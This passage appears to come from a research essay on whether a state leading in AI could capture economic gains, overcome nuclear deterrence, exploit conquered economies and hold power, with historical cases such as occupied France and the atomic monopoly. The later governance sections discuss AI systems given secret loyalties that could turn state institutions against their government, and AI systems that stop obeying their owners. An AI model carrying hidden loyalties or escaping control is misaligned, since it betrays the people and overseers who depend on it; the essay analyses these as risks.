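A dominant AI company might come closer than most firms in Nordhaus's data to charging each customer a separate price. It could sell different levels of capability to different customers, and it might learn enough about their businesses to estimate what each would pay. The 2.2% figure is also an average across half a century of mostly modest innovation, so it doesn't rule out a much larger share for an exceptional technology. It also doesn't cover a state that bans foreign sales. Such a state would earn nothing abroad, but it would also deny foreign buyers any gain, which might be the purpose of the ban.

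A country's share also differs from a firm's because many of the buyers live there. Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's buyers and its firms keep 2.2% of the value of an innovation. The country receives about 27% of the value, made up of that 2.2% and a quarter of the remaining 97.8%. If foreign firms had made the innovation and sold it on the same terms, the country would still have received about 24%. Its *extra* share from leading (s in the earlier formula) is therefore only 2.2%. A government that assumed it would otherwise receive nothing would overestimate its economic reason to lead roughly twelvefold. This calculation holds only if the foreign leader is willing to sell.

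### Who owns what the innovator needs

Imitators and other companies, as well as buyers, can take most of the value. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, explains why innovating firms often earn little from inventions that benefit customers, imitators and other companies in the industry. One reason is that some inventions are easy to copy. Coca-Cola can easily protect its syrup formula because it can sell the drink without revealing how to make it, but the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for allocating resources, is almost impossible to protect. In a revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece describes strong protection as the exception.

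The other part is what a firm needs besides the invention, usually the means to manufacture the product, distribute it and support its users. Teece calls these *complementary assets*. Some are generic, such as ordinary factory equipment that many suppliers offer. Others are specialised and scarce, which gives their owners a strong bargaining position. If the invention is easy to copy, the owner of a scarce asset can make the inventor and the imitators compete for access to it, and in the extreme case can take all the profit.

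The British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a cross-section of the body, in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI was equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already had service networks and a reputation among hospitals, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. By 1978 EMI had lost its market lead. The following year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company had to rescue EMI. IBM, by contrast, succeeded with a personal computer made mostly of standard parts, because its name and retail connections persuaded other companies to write software for it.

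Teece extends the argument to countries. The American company RCA did most of the development of colour television, but foreign factories were more competitive, so American manufacturers did not capture the largest share of the profit. A government can also make access to its market a complementary asset. If it bars foreign innovators from selling or building there, they may have to license their technology to local firms on poor terms. In Davidson's example of German factories, anyone who wanted to profit from AI would have to deal with the German government as well as the factories' owners.

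This doesn't always favour followers. A country that held both the best AI and the scarce assets needed to use it could keep far more than 2.2%. Those assets would probably include chips, data centres and robot factories. Developers can also protect the technique itself by selling access to a model over the internet while keeping its file on their own servers. Similarly, petrochemical companies that license a process often depend on its inventor for the catalyst, because even a full analysis of the catalyst doesn't show them how to make it. The inventor can stop supplying them if they break the terms. A state could likewise cut off a foreign customer's access to a model, although the customer would keep whatever it had already built or learned with it.

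### Why a thousandfold expansion might make fighting pointless

A leader that could take most of the gains might still have little reason to. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that a larger share matters less if AI greatly increases the total. "Paretotopian" combines "utopian" with "Pareto", as in a Pareto-preferred change, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose two states each hold half of the world's resources. If the total stays the same, one state can gain only at the other's expense. If the total grows by half and one state takes 90% of it, the other is left with 30% of what it had. But if the total grows a thousandfold, a state left with only 10% has 200 times what it started with, so both states would be much richer even after a very unequal division.

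Drexler measures the benefit with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. A state that starts with 0.5 and ends with Q gains ln(Q / 0.5). If total resources grow from 1 to 1,000, a state that ends with half gains ln(1,000), or about 6.91, and one that ends with 90% gains ln(1,800), or about 7.50. Increasing the share from half to 90% adds only 0.59, less than a tenth of the gain from an equal split.

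Drexler added in a 2018 talk that trying to take everything risks conflict, and that this risk makes the attempt worse than settling for a fair share. To see how much risk would be too much, suppose a state can either accept an equal split or try to take 90%, and that a failed attempt destroys the expansion and leaves the state with what it has now.

| Growth in total resources | Utility gain from half | Utility gain from 90% | Chance of success needed to justify trying |
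|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | Any |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |

The argument depends heavily on how much an actor would lose if its bid for dominance failed. If the loser still received 10% of the expanded total, the bid would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 73%, whether or not the total had grown. Abundance therefore discourages a bid only if the bid puts the abundance at risk. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories would do so, but a commercial race that the loser survived comfortably might not.

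The utility function also poses a problem. With logarithmic utility, the step from half to 90% is worth 0.59 in every row of the table, so it is small only by comparison. Drexler acknowledges this in a footnote, but argues that real people would care less, since someone living on $100,000 a year would be much keener to move up to $200,000 than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million. That is plausible, but it implies that utility flattens out faster than a logarithm does. With a utility of −1/Q, for example, the step would be worth a thousand times less after the expansion than before.

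Decision-makers would also have to look at the expansion as a whole. If they considered one year of growth at a time, each decision would fall near the top of the table, and grabbing a larger share would keep looking attractive. Drexler says his argument needs a single decision covering the entire change, so governments would have to believe in a thousandfold expansion before it happened.

Two other points strengthen Drexler's case. Many of the gains, such as designs or medical knowledge, would be non-rival, meaning that one actor's use would not leave less for others. And no state can be confident of winning, as *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues. Algorithms might improve in ways that make existing advantages obsolete, and new weapons often perform unpredictably in war. A state may not know what its rival has stolen. In 2023, for example, the United States discovered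 that a Chinese hacking operation known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some of its critical infrastructure for years.

Drexler thinks such uncertainty should push states towards cooperation. It could also push them away from it, because a state that is unsure of winning can't rule out a rival's victory. Drexler accepts that one side might eventually gain an enormous military advantage, and that it might become clear in advance which side would.

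Drexler also concedes that abundance doesn't satisfy every desire. Concern about relative status may be manageable. In the 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft, so that everyone was rich but the ranking was unchanged. But *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". More resources can't give two governments power over each other, and wealth doesn't make a state secure if a stronger neighbour might attack it. Drexler answers that AI could help states build effective defences and verify that others aren't preparing to strike, but they would need those defences before they could safely stop competing.

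### States that do not want to sell

Most of the evidence that innovators keep little of the value they create comes from firms that wanted to sell. The innovators Nordhaus studied could profit only by offering buyers a better deal than the old technology did. EMI had to put its scanners in hospitals, where competitors could study them. A state seeking dominance might keep its best AI systems for its own laboratories and armed forces, in which case neither Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate nor EMI's experience would be a good guide to how much value it could keep.

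The same objection applies to Hanson's position. He and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, and a commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) argued that Hanson's case doesn't carry over to states, which have far more research resources than a single team and are better at keeping secrets. The commenter gave nuclear weapons as an example. By the commenter's account, Hanson saw the Manhattan Project as a wartime anomaly and thought that attempts to restrict other technologies, such as encryption and supercomputers, hadn't worked for long. The commenter replied that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, which would be a very long time if AI were rapidly improving itself.

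Both could be right. Four years is too short for a monopoly to pay for itself as an investment in future prosperity, unless the economy is growing extraordinarily fast, but it may be long enough to win a war. As with Davidson's trade barriers, refusing to sell makes more sense for a state that wants power than for one that wants prosperity. To prosper, a state has to let its own hospitals, factories and software companies use AI, because most of the economic value comes from that use. But the more widely AI spreads at home, the more people and companies a rival can learn from.

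## Whether dominance could be turned into rule over other societies

A state that kept its best AI to itself for the sake of power would still have to turn its lead into control over other countries. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it couldn't take over a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. That argument doesn't cover the many countries without one, and some past conquerors extracted a great deal of wealth from modern economies.

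### Wealth, weapons and nuclear deterrence

Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on how its forces compared with an attacker's, which in turn depended on its population, economy and allies. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons changed this because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The country needs a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do terrible damage in return. Once it has that, the attacker's extra tanks, warheads and factories make little difference.

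Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. The US economy is almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*). Even so, the United States can't safely invade and has failed to make the Kim government give up its weapons programme. If a thousandfold economic advantage gives the United States so little control, a larger one gained through AI might not give it much more. North Korea is an imperfect test, though, because it survived for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, with China as an ally and Seoul within range of its conventional weapons.

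Nuclear states can still fight each other. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side willing to run the greater risk wins, and this is often the side that cares more about the outcome.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what this implies. Suppose a state values what is at stake at V and would lose L in a nuclear war. If it stands firm, it faces a probability p of war and otherwise gets what it wants. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as (1 − p)V is greater than pL, so the highest risk it will accept is

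V / (V + L)

With L set at 1,000 for both sides:

| Stake | Value to leader | Value to defender | Highest risk leader accepts | Highest risk defender accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disputed island | 20 | 10 | 2% | 1% |
| Defender's independence | 100 | 900 | 9% | 47% |
| Defender's independence, if ruling it pays far more | 1,600 | 900 | 62% | 47% |

The formula doesn't include the size of each side's army. Army size still matters somewhat in practice, because the side that is losing the conventional battle has to be the one that raises the nuclear risk. The last row shows a limit to Fearon's argument. A government that expected enormous gains from ruling its rival might accept more nuclear risk than a defender fighting for its independence, so deterrence depends partly on how much the government expects to gain.

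Deterrence also doesn't cover much of what a nuclear state might want to protect. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake to threaten nuclear war credibly. Nuclear powers generally fight proxy wars with conventional weapons, and a country with much better AI could expect to win them. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory but would lose the power to police the rest of the world. Fearon similarly accepts that a leader in AI might seize marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did when it used drones to help take Nagorno-Karabakh.

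Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The others have an ally's promise of protection or no nuclear protection at all, so by Fearon's argument a dominant state could still coerce many countries. Some of them might respond by building their own nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AGI to make weapons of mass destruction, possibly including nuclear ones, easier to acquire. That would put more countries beyond a leader's control, but it would also make the world more dangerous for everyone.

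### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The weak point in Fearon's argument is the assumption that second-strike forces would survive. That assumption would fail only if AI let the leading actor destroy an opponent's weapons before the opponent could use them, or block nearly all of those that remained. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike has to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 hidden launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, it will destroy all 200 only 13% of the time, and on average two will survive. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% per launcher. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike at full scale, and Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of an attack that depends on thousands of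 untested steps.

Defenders can make the task harder, often without advanced technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that China and Russia could cover roads with nets, build decoy launchers and reduce the signals that real launchers send. AI might help an attacker pick out a submarine's sound from the ocean's background noise, but oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about submarines becoming easy to detect at sea could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.

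A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders might disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Countries can isolate these systems from outside networks more than they do now. Some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States are at least 700 metres underground, according to Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

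Missile defence faces a different problem because a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory and hide them there in advance. Governments do badly at keeping out illegal drugs, so a leading actor probably couldn't be confident of finding every device.

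Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case on the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale argues that disarming a major nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leading actor might then be able to afford large numbers of radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, satellites with lasers that can see up to 200 metres below the surface, and underwater drones to follow the submarines they find. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

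The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. If the leader's interceptors fell to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader would win.

However, that is a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. A much richer leader might be willing to spend at that rate, but the lagging country could still keep up for a while, particularly with decoys that cost far less than missiles.

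Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold figure also looks thin. It includes the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on production. If AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by 68–80%. Pimpale expects some savings there, since production includes a lot of engineering and many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. But Pimpale also says that the forecast doesn't need progress in robotics, and without better robots it is hard to see where the rest of the saving would come from.

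The speed of change may matter more than the cost. Countries have kept their deterrents working since the 1950s because new threats appeared slowly enough for them to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that automated military research could put the leader years, decades or even centuries ahead before its rivals could react. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who generally expect deterrence to hold, concede that fully automated AI research might produce threats nobody can foresee. Fearon replies that if people can assume any capability that physics permits, no policy can be shown to work and discussion becomes pointless. That is a fair objection to how people argue, but it doesn't show that such a leap won't happen.

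Fearon is probably right about a leader that is a few years ahead if weapons development continues at roughly its present pace. Rivals could put up nets and decoys within months, and the leader would have to risk its cities on an attack it had never tried. His case is much weaker if the leader can design and build new systems before others can build countermeasures. Even then, a frightened government would have desperate options. Goldstein and Salib mention systems that launch automatically unless someone stops them, and a hidden stockpile that a country could set off on its own soil to damage the world's climate. Missile defence would be useless against the stockpile, which would not need to be delivered by missile. Both measures would also raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

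### What conquerors have extracted

The leader might gain control of some other countries, either because they have no nuclear weapons or because it has neutralised the weapons they have. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) found that ruthless occupiers of modern economies could suppress resistance, make people collaborate and extract a great deal. Many scholars had assumed that such conquests couldn't pay, because a nationalist population would strike, commit sabotage and work slowly. The book examined German rule in Belgium and Luxembourg during the First World War, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire, Nazi rule in western Europe and Soviet rule in eastern Europe.

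France is the most striking case. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, compare its payments to Germany with its output:

| Year | Payments to Germany as a share of French GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 (part of year) | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of year) | 27.9% |

These figures exclude outright seizures, but they somewhat overstate the burden because official GDP missed a large black market. In total, France paid Germany the equivalent of 111% of its pre-war annual GDP. Occhino and colleagues, citing Liberman, report that Germany took an even higher share from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway.

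Germany got this money without having to run the French economy. It demanded 400 million francs a day for the "costs of occupation", far more than the occupation cost, and left the French government to raise it, which it did about 30% through taxes, 36% by borrowing and 34% by creating money. Germany also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued its currency by at least half, so its army could buy French goods cheaply. Collaborating officials did much of the work that might otherwise have made the occupation a quagmire.

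Liberman estimates that a conquered industrial economy is worth about half as much to its ruler as a committed ally of the same size. *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) points out that this figure leaves out the cost of conquest and of the enemies it creates. Liberman accepts that these costs make most expansion unprofitable. Germany's conquests, for example, provoked a coalition that defeated and divided it. An AI leader so far ahead that no coalition could threaten it would avoid much of this cost, so Liberman's findings would be more relevant to it than they were to Hitler.

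Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that Liberman's findings apply to today's richest economies. One objection is that Liberman could study only countries that had already lost, and a population that gives in easily on the battlefield may also give in easily afterwards. Britain might have been much harder for Germany to exploit than France was.

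Liberman's only case after 1945 is his weakest. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany immediately after the war, but its empire later became expensive. Brooks cites a RAND estimate that the empire cost up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980, with 64% of that going to eastern Europe. In 1988, a report that put the yearly subsidy to the eastern European allies at $17 billion shocked the Soviet premier.

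Brooks also argues that economies have changed in ways that make them harder to exploit, even if nobody resists. An occupier can see whether a farm worker is digging but can't easily tell whether an engineer is thinking hard or idling. Close supervision would help, but it tends to reduce innovation, which matters much more in an advanced economy than in a farming one. Investors would also hesitate to fund new ideas under a ruler who might confiscate the proceeds. Skilled people might escape, and machinery the occupier shipped home might be of little use without the workers who know how to run it.

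Production is also more spread out across countries. A conqueror once could have seized a whole car industry by taking one country, but it might now get only a transmission factory, with the engines and bodies made elsewhere. Foreign companies would then look for another supplier of transmissions. Money can leave even faster than people. When Iraq took Kuwait City in 1990, its forces found that the money in the bank accounts had already been sent abroad electronically.

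Brooks considers none of these arguments decisive alone. They are mostly deductions, because nobody has conquered and occupied an economy as knowledge-intensive as Japan's or Germany's is today. AI would weaken several of them. A ruler whose own AI systems did the engineering wouldn't need to watch conquered engineers for idleness or worry much about their leaving. The ruler could also use AI to supply the missing innovation and perhaps to learn to operate captured machinery without the original workers.

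AI could make conquered people easier to control, but it could also reduce the economic gain from ruling them. In 1943, Germany needed French workers and factories because it couldn't quickly create more of its own. A country with abundant AI and robots would have less use for another country's labour and would mainly want its land, energy, minerals and specialised equipment. Conquered people would then have less leverage, because their refusal to work would no longer do the ruler much harm.

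How long the ruler expects to stay matters too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a conquered economy produces 100 a year. A harsh ruler takes 37% of output, which then shrinks by 10% a year, while a gentler one takes 10% and output grows by 5% a year. The gentler ruler collects more per year after about nine years, but more in total only after about twenty. A leader that expected rivals to catch up in three years would therefore gain more by plundering. Brooks makes a similar point using the economist Mancur Olson's term "roving bandit" for a foreign invader, which has little reason to protect investment because it may not stay long enough to benefit.

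### Governing a transformed world

A leader that plunders a society for a short time can leave most of the governing to local officials. A leader that wanted to hold its position for decades would have to govern, and Fearon doubts that AI could work out how by calculation alone. Even with a brilliant design, building a drone swarm takes factories, suppliers and thousands of small decisions. The people involved know things that the planner doesn't, and they have different goals.

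Fearon supports this with two results from the theory of collective choice, both of which are proofs that no amount of intelligence can get around. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine everyone's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking while meeting a short list of modest conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows, roughly, that any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes sometimes gives somebody a reason to misstate their preferences.

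But both theorems make an exception for dictatorship. Arrow's theorem assumes that no single person's ranking always decides the outcome, and a voting rule that always follows one person's wishes gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. The theorems therefore limit a ruler who wants to satisfy the people it rules, but not one who only wants to impose its own preferences.

Such a ruler would still need accurate information. Factory managers who expect a higher quota if they admit to spare capacity will probably hide it, as Soviet managers often did. AI could reduce this problem by measuring the machines' output directly or by running the factory. It would have more trouble finding out what people want, because people reveal much of that only when they are free to choose. But a ruler that didn't depend on its subjects' cooperation might not care. Central planning with AI could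 therefore be tolerably good at producing weapons and power stations even if it did little to make people's lives pleasant.

Rulers also depend on people who may disobey them. The Soviet Union equipped the armies of eastern Europe but, as Brooks notes, could hardly count on Czechoslovak and Hungarian soldiers after invading their countries. Rulers usually respond by sending more of their own troops and officials, which is expensive and creates new opportunities for disloyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this dependence. Seizing or holding power has always required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but leaders could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person.

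This would make the loyalty of the systems' designers far more important. One concern is that someone could build *secret loyalties* into an AI system, so that it appeared to serve the state but actually served whoever had tampered with it. A government can usually survive a disloyal clerk, but if the same model runs the police, the tax office and the army, one hidden instruction could turn all of them against the government at once. Using several independently built models would reduce that risk, but the government would have to coordinate them and trust more developers.

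Subjects may refuse to obey even if every official is loyal. Fearon doubts that AI propaganda could get large majorities to agree on whatever a ruler wanted, and expects it to produce more distrust and division instead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the United States failed to defeat the Taliban in two decades despite its vastly greater wealth and power. But the occupation of France shows that an occupier can collect a great deal without winning people over, provided it is brutal enough. Liberman argued in 1996 that computers and cameras would help the police at least as much as the resistance, and AI has made it far easier to search the footage. Liberman also thought that a conqueror could force people who didn't grow their own food to choose between work and starvation. If robots did most of the work, the conqueror could still threaten starvation, but strikers would lose their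 leverage.

A leader could instead give people reasons to consent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note on how the first AGI project might come to govern the world, recommends that countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the technology or attack before it was finished. Sharing benefits would make power easier to hold, but the leader would keep a smaller share of them. The promise of sovereignty would also have to limit the leader, or others would have little reason to believe it.

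Rapid change would make any political settlement hard to maintain. Forethought proposes that a coalition governing an AGI project should fix each member's voting power in advance. If votes followed population, a country might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens or raising children with artificial wombs and robots. But as real populations changed, fixed votes could become badly out of proportion to them. Forethought suggests a temporary arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after some years, with AI to advise them. That would let them learn from experience, but the member that had gained the most power might refuse to renegotiate.

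Even a successful ruler eventually dies or becomes unable to rule. Heirs may be incompetent or have different goals, and rivals often use a succession to reopen questions the old ruler had settled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could solve this problem. People could preserve an exact description of the values they wanted to promote, since digital systems can keep many copies and correct any that change. AI-run institutions could then pursue those values for millions or even trillions of years.

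This conclusion is about what would be technically feasible if someone had enough control to set up such institutions. It doesn't show that a leader whose rivals were still catching up would gain that much control. The ruler would also have to decide very early what to preserve, and any mistake might be as permanent as everything else that was preserved. Allowing for correction would mean letting successors choose differently to some extent, which a ruler who wanted a lasting dictatorship would try to prevent.

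### Who would do the ruling

AI systems that could make a state less dependent on foreign collaborators could also make its leaders less dependent on their own citizens. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies, the few people controlling it would have the same advantage at home. A company's management or part of the security services could then stage a coup with a much better chance of success. Even if the country won the race to superintelligence, most of its citizens might get none of the benefits.

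Forethought describes how so few people could end up in control. Someone has to decide which instructions the first AGI will follow when its written rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. By default, this would probably be the project's governing board. In a private company, the chief executive might collude with the board, or stop obeying it once the system was powerful enough. Forethought considers a company less likely than a state to govern the world, because the company's home government starts with more force and could seize the company. But a hurried seizure might only transfer the same power to a few officials.

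In Fearon's view, if AI could overcome every obstacle he describes, including nuclear deterrence and human resistance, no system of accountability would be secure enough for citizens to trust even their own government with it. A government that justifies racing by assuming AI will make deterrence useless abroad can't reasonably assume that courts, elections and a professional army will still restrain whoever controls that AI at home.

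Institutions might help if they acted early. Several agencies could share control of the systems, and developers could train the AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Katzke and Futerman think such safeguards would be hard to build in a race, because the state would have to work quickly and in secret. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, in which other members could object if one became authoritarian.

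Katzke and Futerman describe war with rivals, loss of control over the AI and concentration of power at home as successive barriers that a state must get past to win. If, as an illustration, a state had an 80% chance of getting past each one, it would have only a 51% chance of getting past all three. A prize of 1,600 would then have an expected value of about 820, before subtracting the damage from failure. A state's leaders and its citizens should probably make this calculation differently, because a leader who expects to be among the few people in control might count a domestic takeover as a success.

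Every reply that relies on AI administrators, soldiers or guardians also assumes that AI will do what its owner wants. Forethought's 2026 note explicitly assumes that alignment (getting AI to pursue its developers' intended goals) is achievable, and lists a takeover by misaligned AI as another possible outcome. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI capable of beating every other military would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave its developers less time to learn how to control it. Competition would also push them to spend less on learning this. A ruler that had replaced its soldiers and officials with such systems would have few people to call on if the systems stopped obeying.

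## How long earlier technological leads lasted

A state that wanted to govern other societies for decades would need a lead that lasted as long. Leads in earlier technologies have lasted from a few months to most of a century, depending a good deal on what a rival needed besides the basic idea.

### How quickly companies learn from each other

In a 1985 study, Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon technical information reached their competitors. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had details of how the new product or process worked within about a year.

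A firm that knows how a rival's product works still needs time and money to copy it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises a 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, which found that imitating a new product cost on average about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The study covered 48 products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, and looked only at legal imitation. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of copying the other 14. Costs included everything from research to building a factory and starting to market the product.

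The cost of copying varied widely between products. For about half of them, it was either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Patents don't disclose that kind of know-how, and they gave little protection. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%, or about 30% for prescription drugs. For two of the products, a patent would have made copying easier, because the innovator would have had to reveal what it was keeping secret.

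The 70% figure measures how long the imitator worked, so the lag also depends on when it started. Learning early that a project exists can save a rival as much time as stealing the design. Suppose an innovator takes five years to bring a product to market and an imitator needs three and a half. An imitator that starts when the product goes on sale will be three and a half years behind. One that hears about the project two years before the launch, and starts then, will be a year and a half behind.

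*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* later used citations to measure diffusion and found it somewhat slower, with a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Competitors probably hear of new work before they cite it, so these figures needn't conflict with Mansfield's.

The companies described above were selling products, and many of them deliberately spread their technology abroad. For most of the 1960s, about 27% of the technologies that American multinationals passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries were less than five years old. Mansfield reports that the share was about 75% from 1969 to 1978. A government that wants to keep a lead at home has to stop technology from spreading abroad, and Britain tried to do so for more than a century.

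### Britain's textile machinery

In 1718 the British Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled artisans to work abroad. Artisans who ignored an order to come home could lose their property and their status as British subjects. From 1750 Parliament also banned exports of textile tools and machines, extending the ban to new kinds as the industry developed. It let artisans leave freely from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

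The techniques spread abroad anyway. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. By 1784 the merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a similar mill near Düsseldorf, with machine parts and skilled help from England. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown bought spinning machines modelled on Arkwright's but couldn't get them to work properly. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill, emigrated in 1789 without telling anyone his trade and had machines spinning cotton for Brown's firm by the end of 1790.

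Brown's failure suggests that Britain was right to worry about artisans as well as machines. But one well-trained person could take most of the knowledge a mill needed abroad, and officials couldn't question everyone who boarded a ship. British machine makers also wanted foreign customers and lobbied against the export ban.

Britain still gained a great deal. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 4% in 1800, 10% in 1830 and 20% in 1860, and peaked at about 23% around 1880. Most of that rise came after 1830, when Britain was relaxing or had already dropped the bans, so the bans probably explain little of it. Britain lost the secret of Arkwright's machines within about 20 years, but it kept improving them and had cheap coal and a large experienced workforce. Its lead in industry therefore lasted far longer than its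 lead in any one technique. Foreign buyers also benefited long before foreign industry caught up. The price of fine cotton yarn fell by more than four fifths between 1786 and 1807, which fits Nordhaus's finding that buyers get most of the value of an innovation.

Sytsma is right that Britain's commanding lead in machinery eroded, as several others did. But a state that expected to stay ahead for most of a century would hardly be deterred by the prospect of eventually losing its lead.

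### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had ideas for a better design, but their political leaders insisted on copying the American one because they knew it worked.

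The spies couldn't supply uranium, however, and the Soviet Union had very little in 1945. It seized stocks in Germany, took over mines in eastern Europe and used prison labour to build a plutonium plant in the Urals. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had thought a Soviet bomb might take up to 20 years. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A leader that plans around the length of its lead can therefore badly misjudge it.

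Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the bomb. President Truman's government decided against preventive war. NSC-68, a major strategy paper of April 1950, explained that most Americans would find such a war repugnant and that it probably wouldn't force the Soviet Union to surrender.

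The military case for it was weak too. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of officers studied the air force's plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing could kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30–40%, but concluded that it wouldn't defeat the Soviet Union by itself. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

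The United States gained less from its nuclear monopoly than it had hoped. The bomb helped end the war with Japan. But the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin a few months later. The bomb may have made the United States more willing to promise to defend western Europe. It may also have deterred a Soviet invasion, but that is hard to tell because the Soviet Union was exhausted and may never have planned one.

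The United States kept its lead in nuclear weapons after losing its monopoly. In 1962 it still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but by then a war would have been far more dangerous for Americans than in 1948.

### Weapons that are hard to copy

The Soviet bomb was simple compared with a modern fighter aircraft. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become so complex that stolen designs no longer let a rival catch up quickly. It compares Germany's imitation of HMS Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the American F-22.

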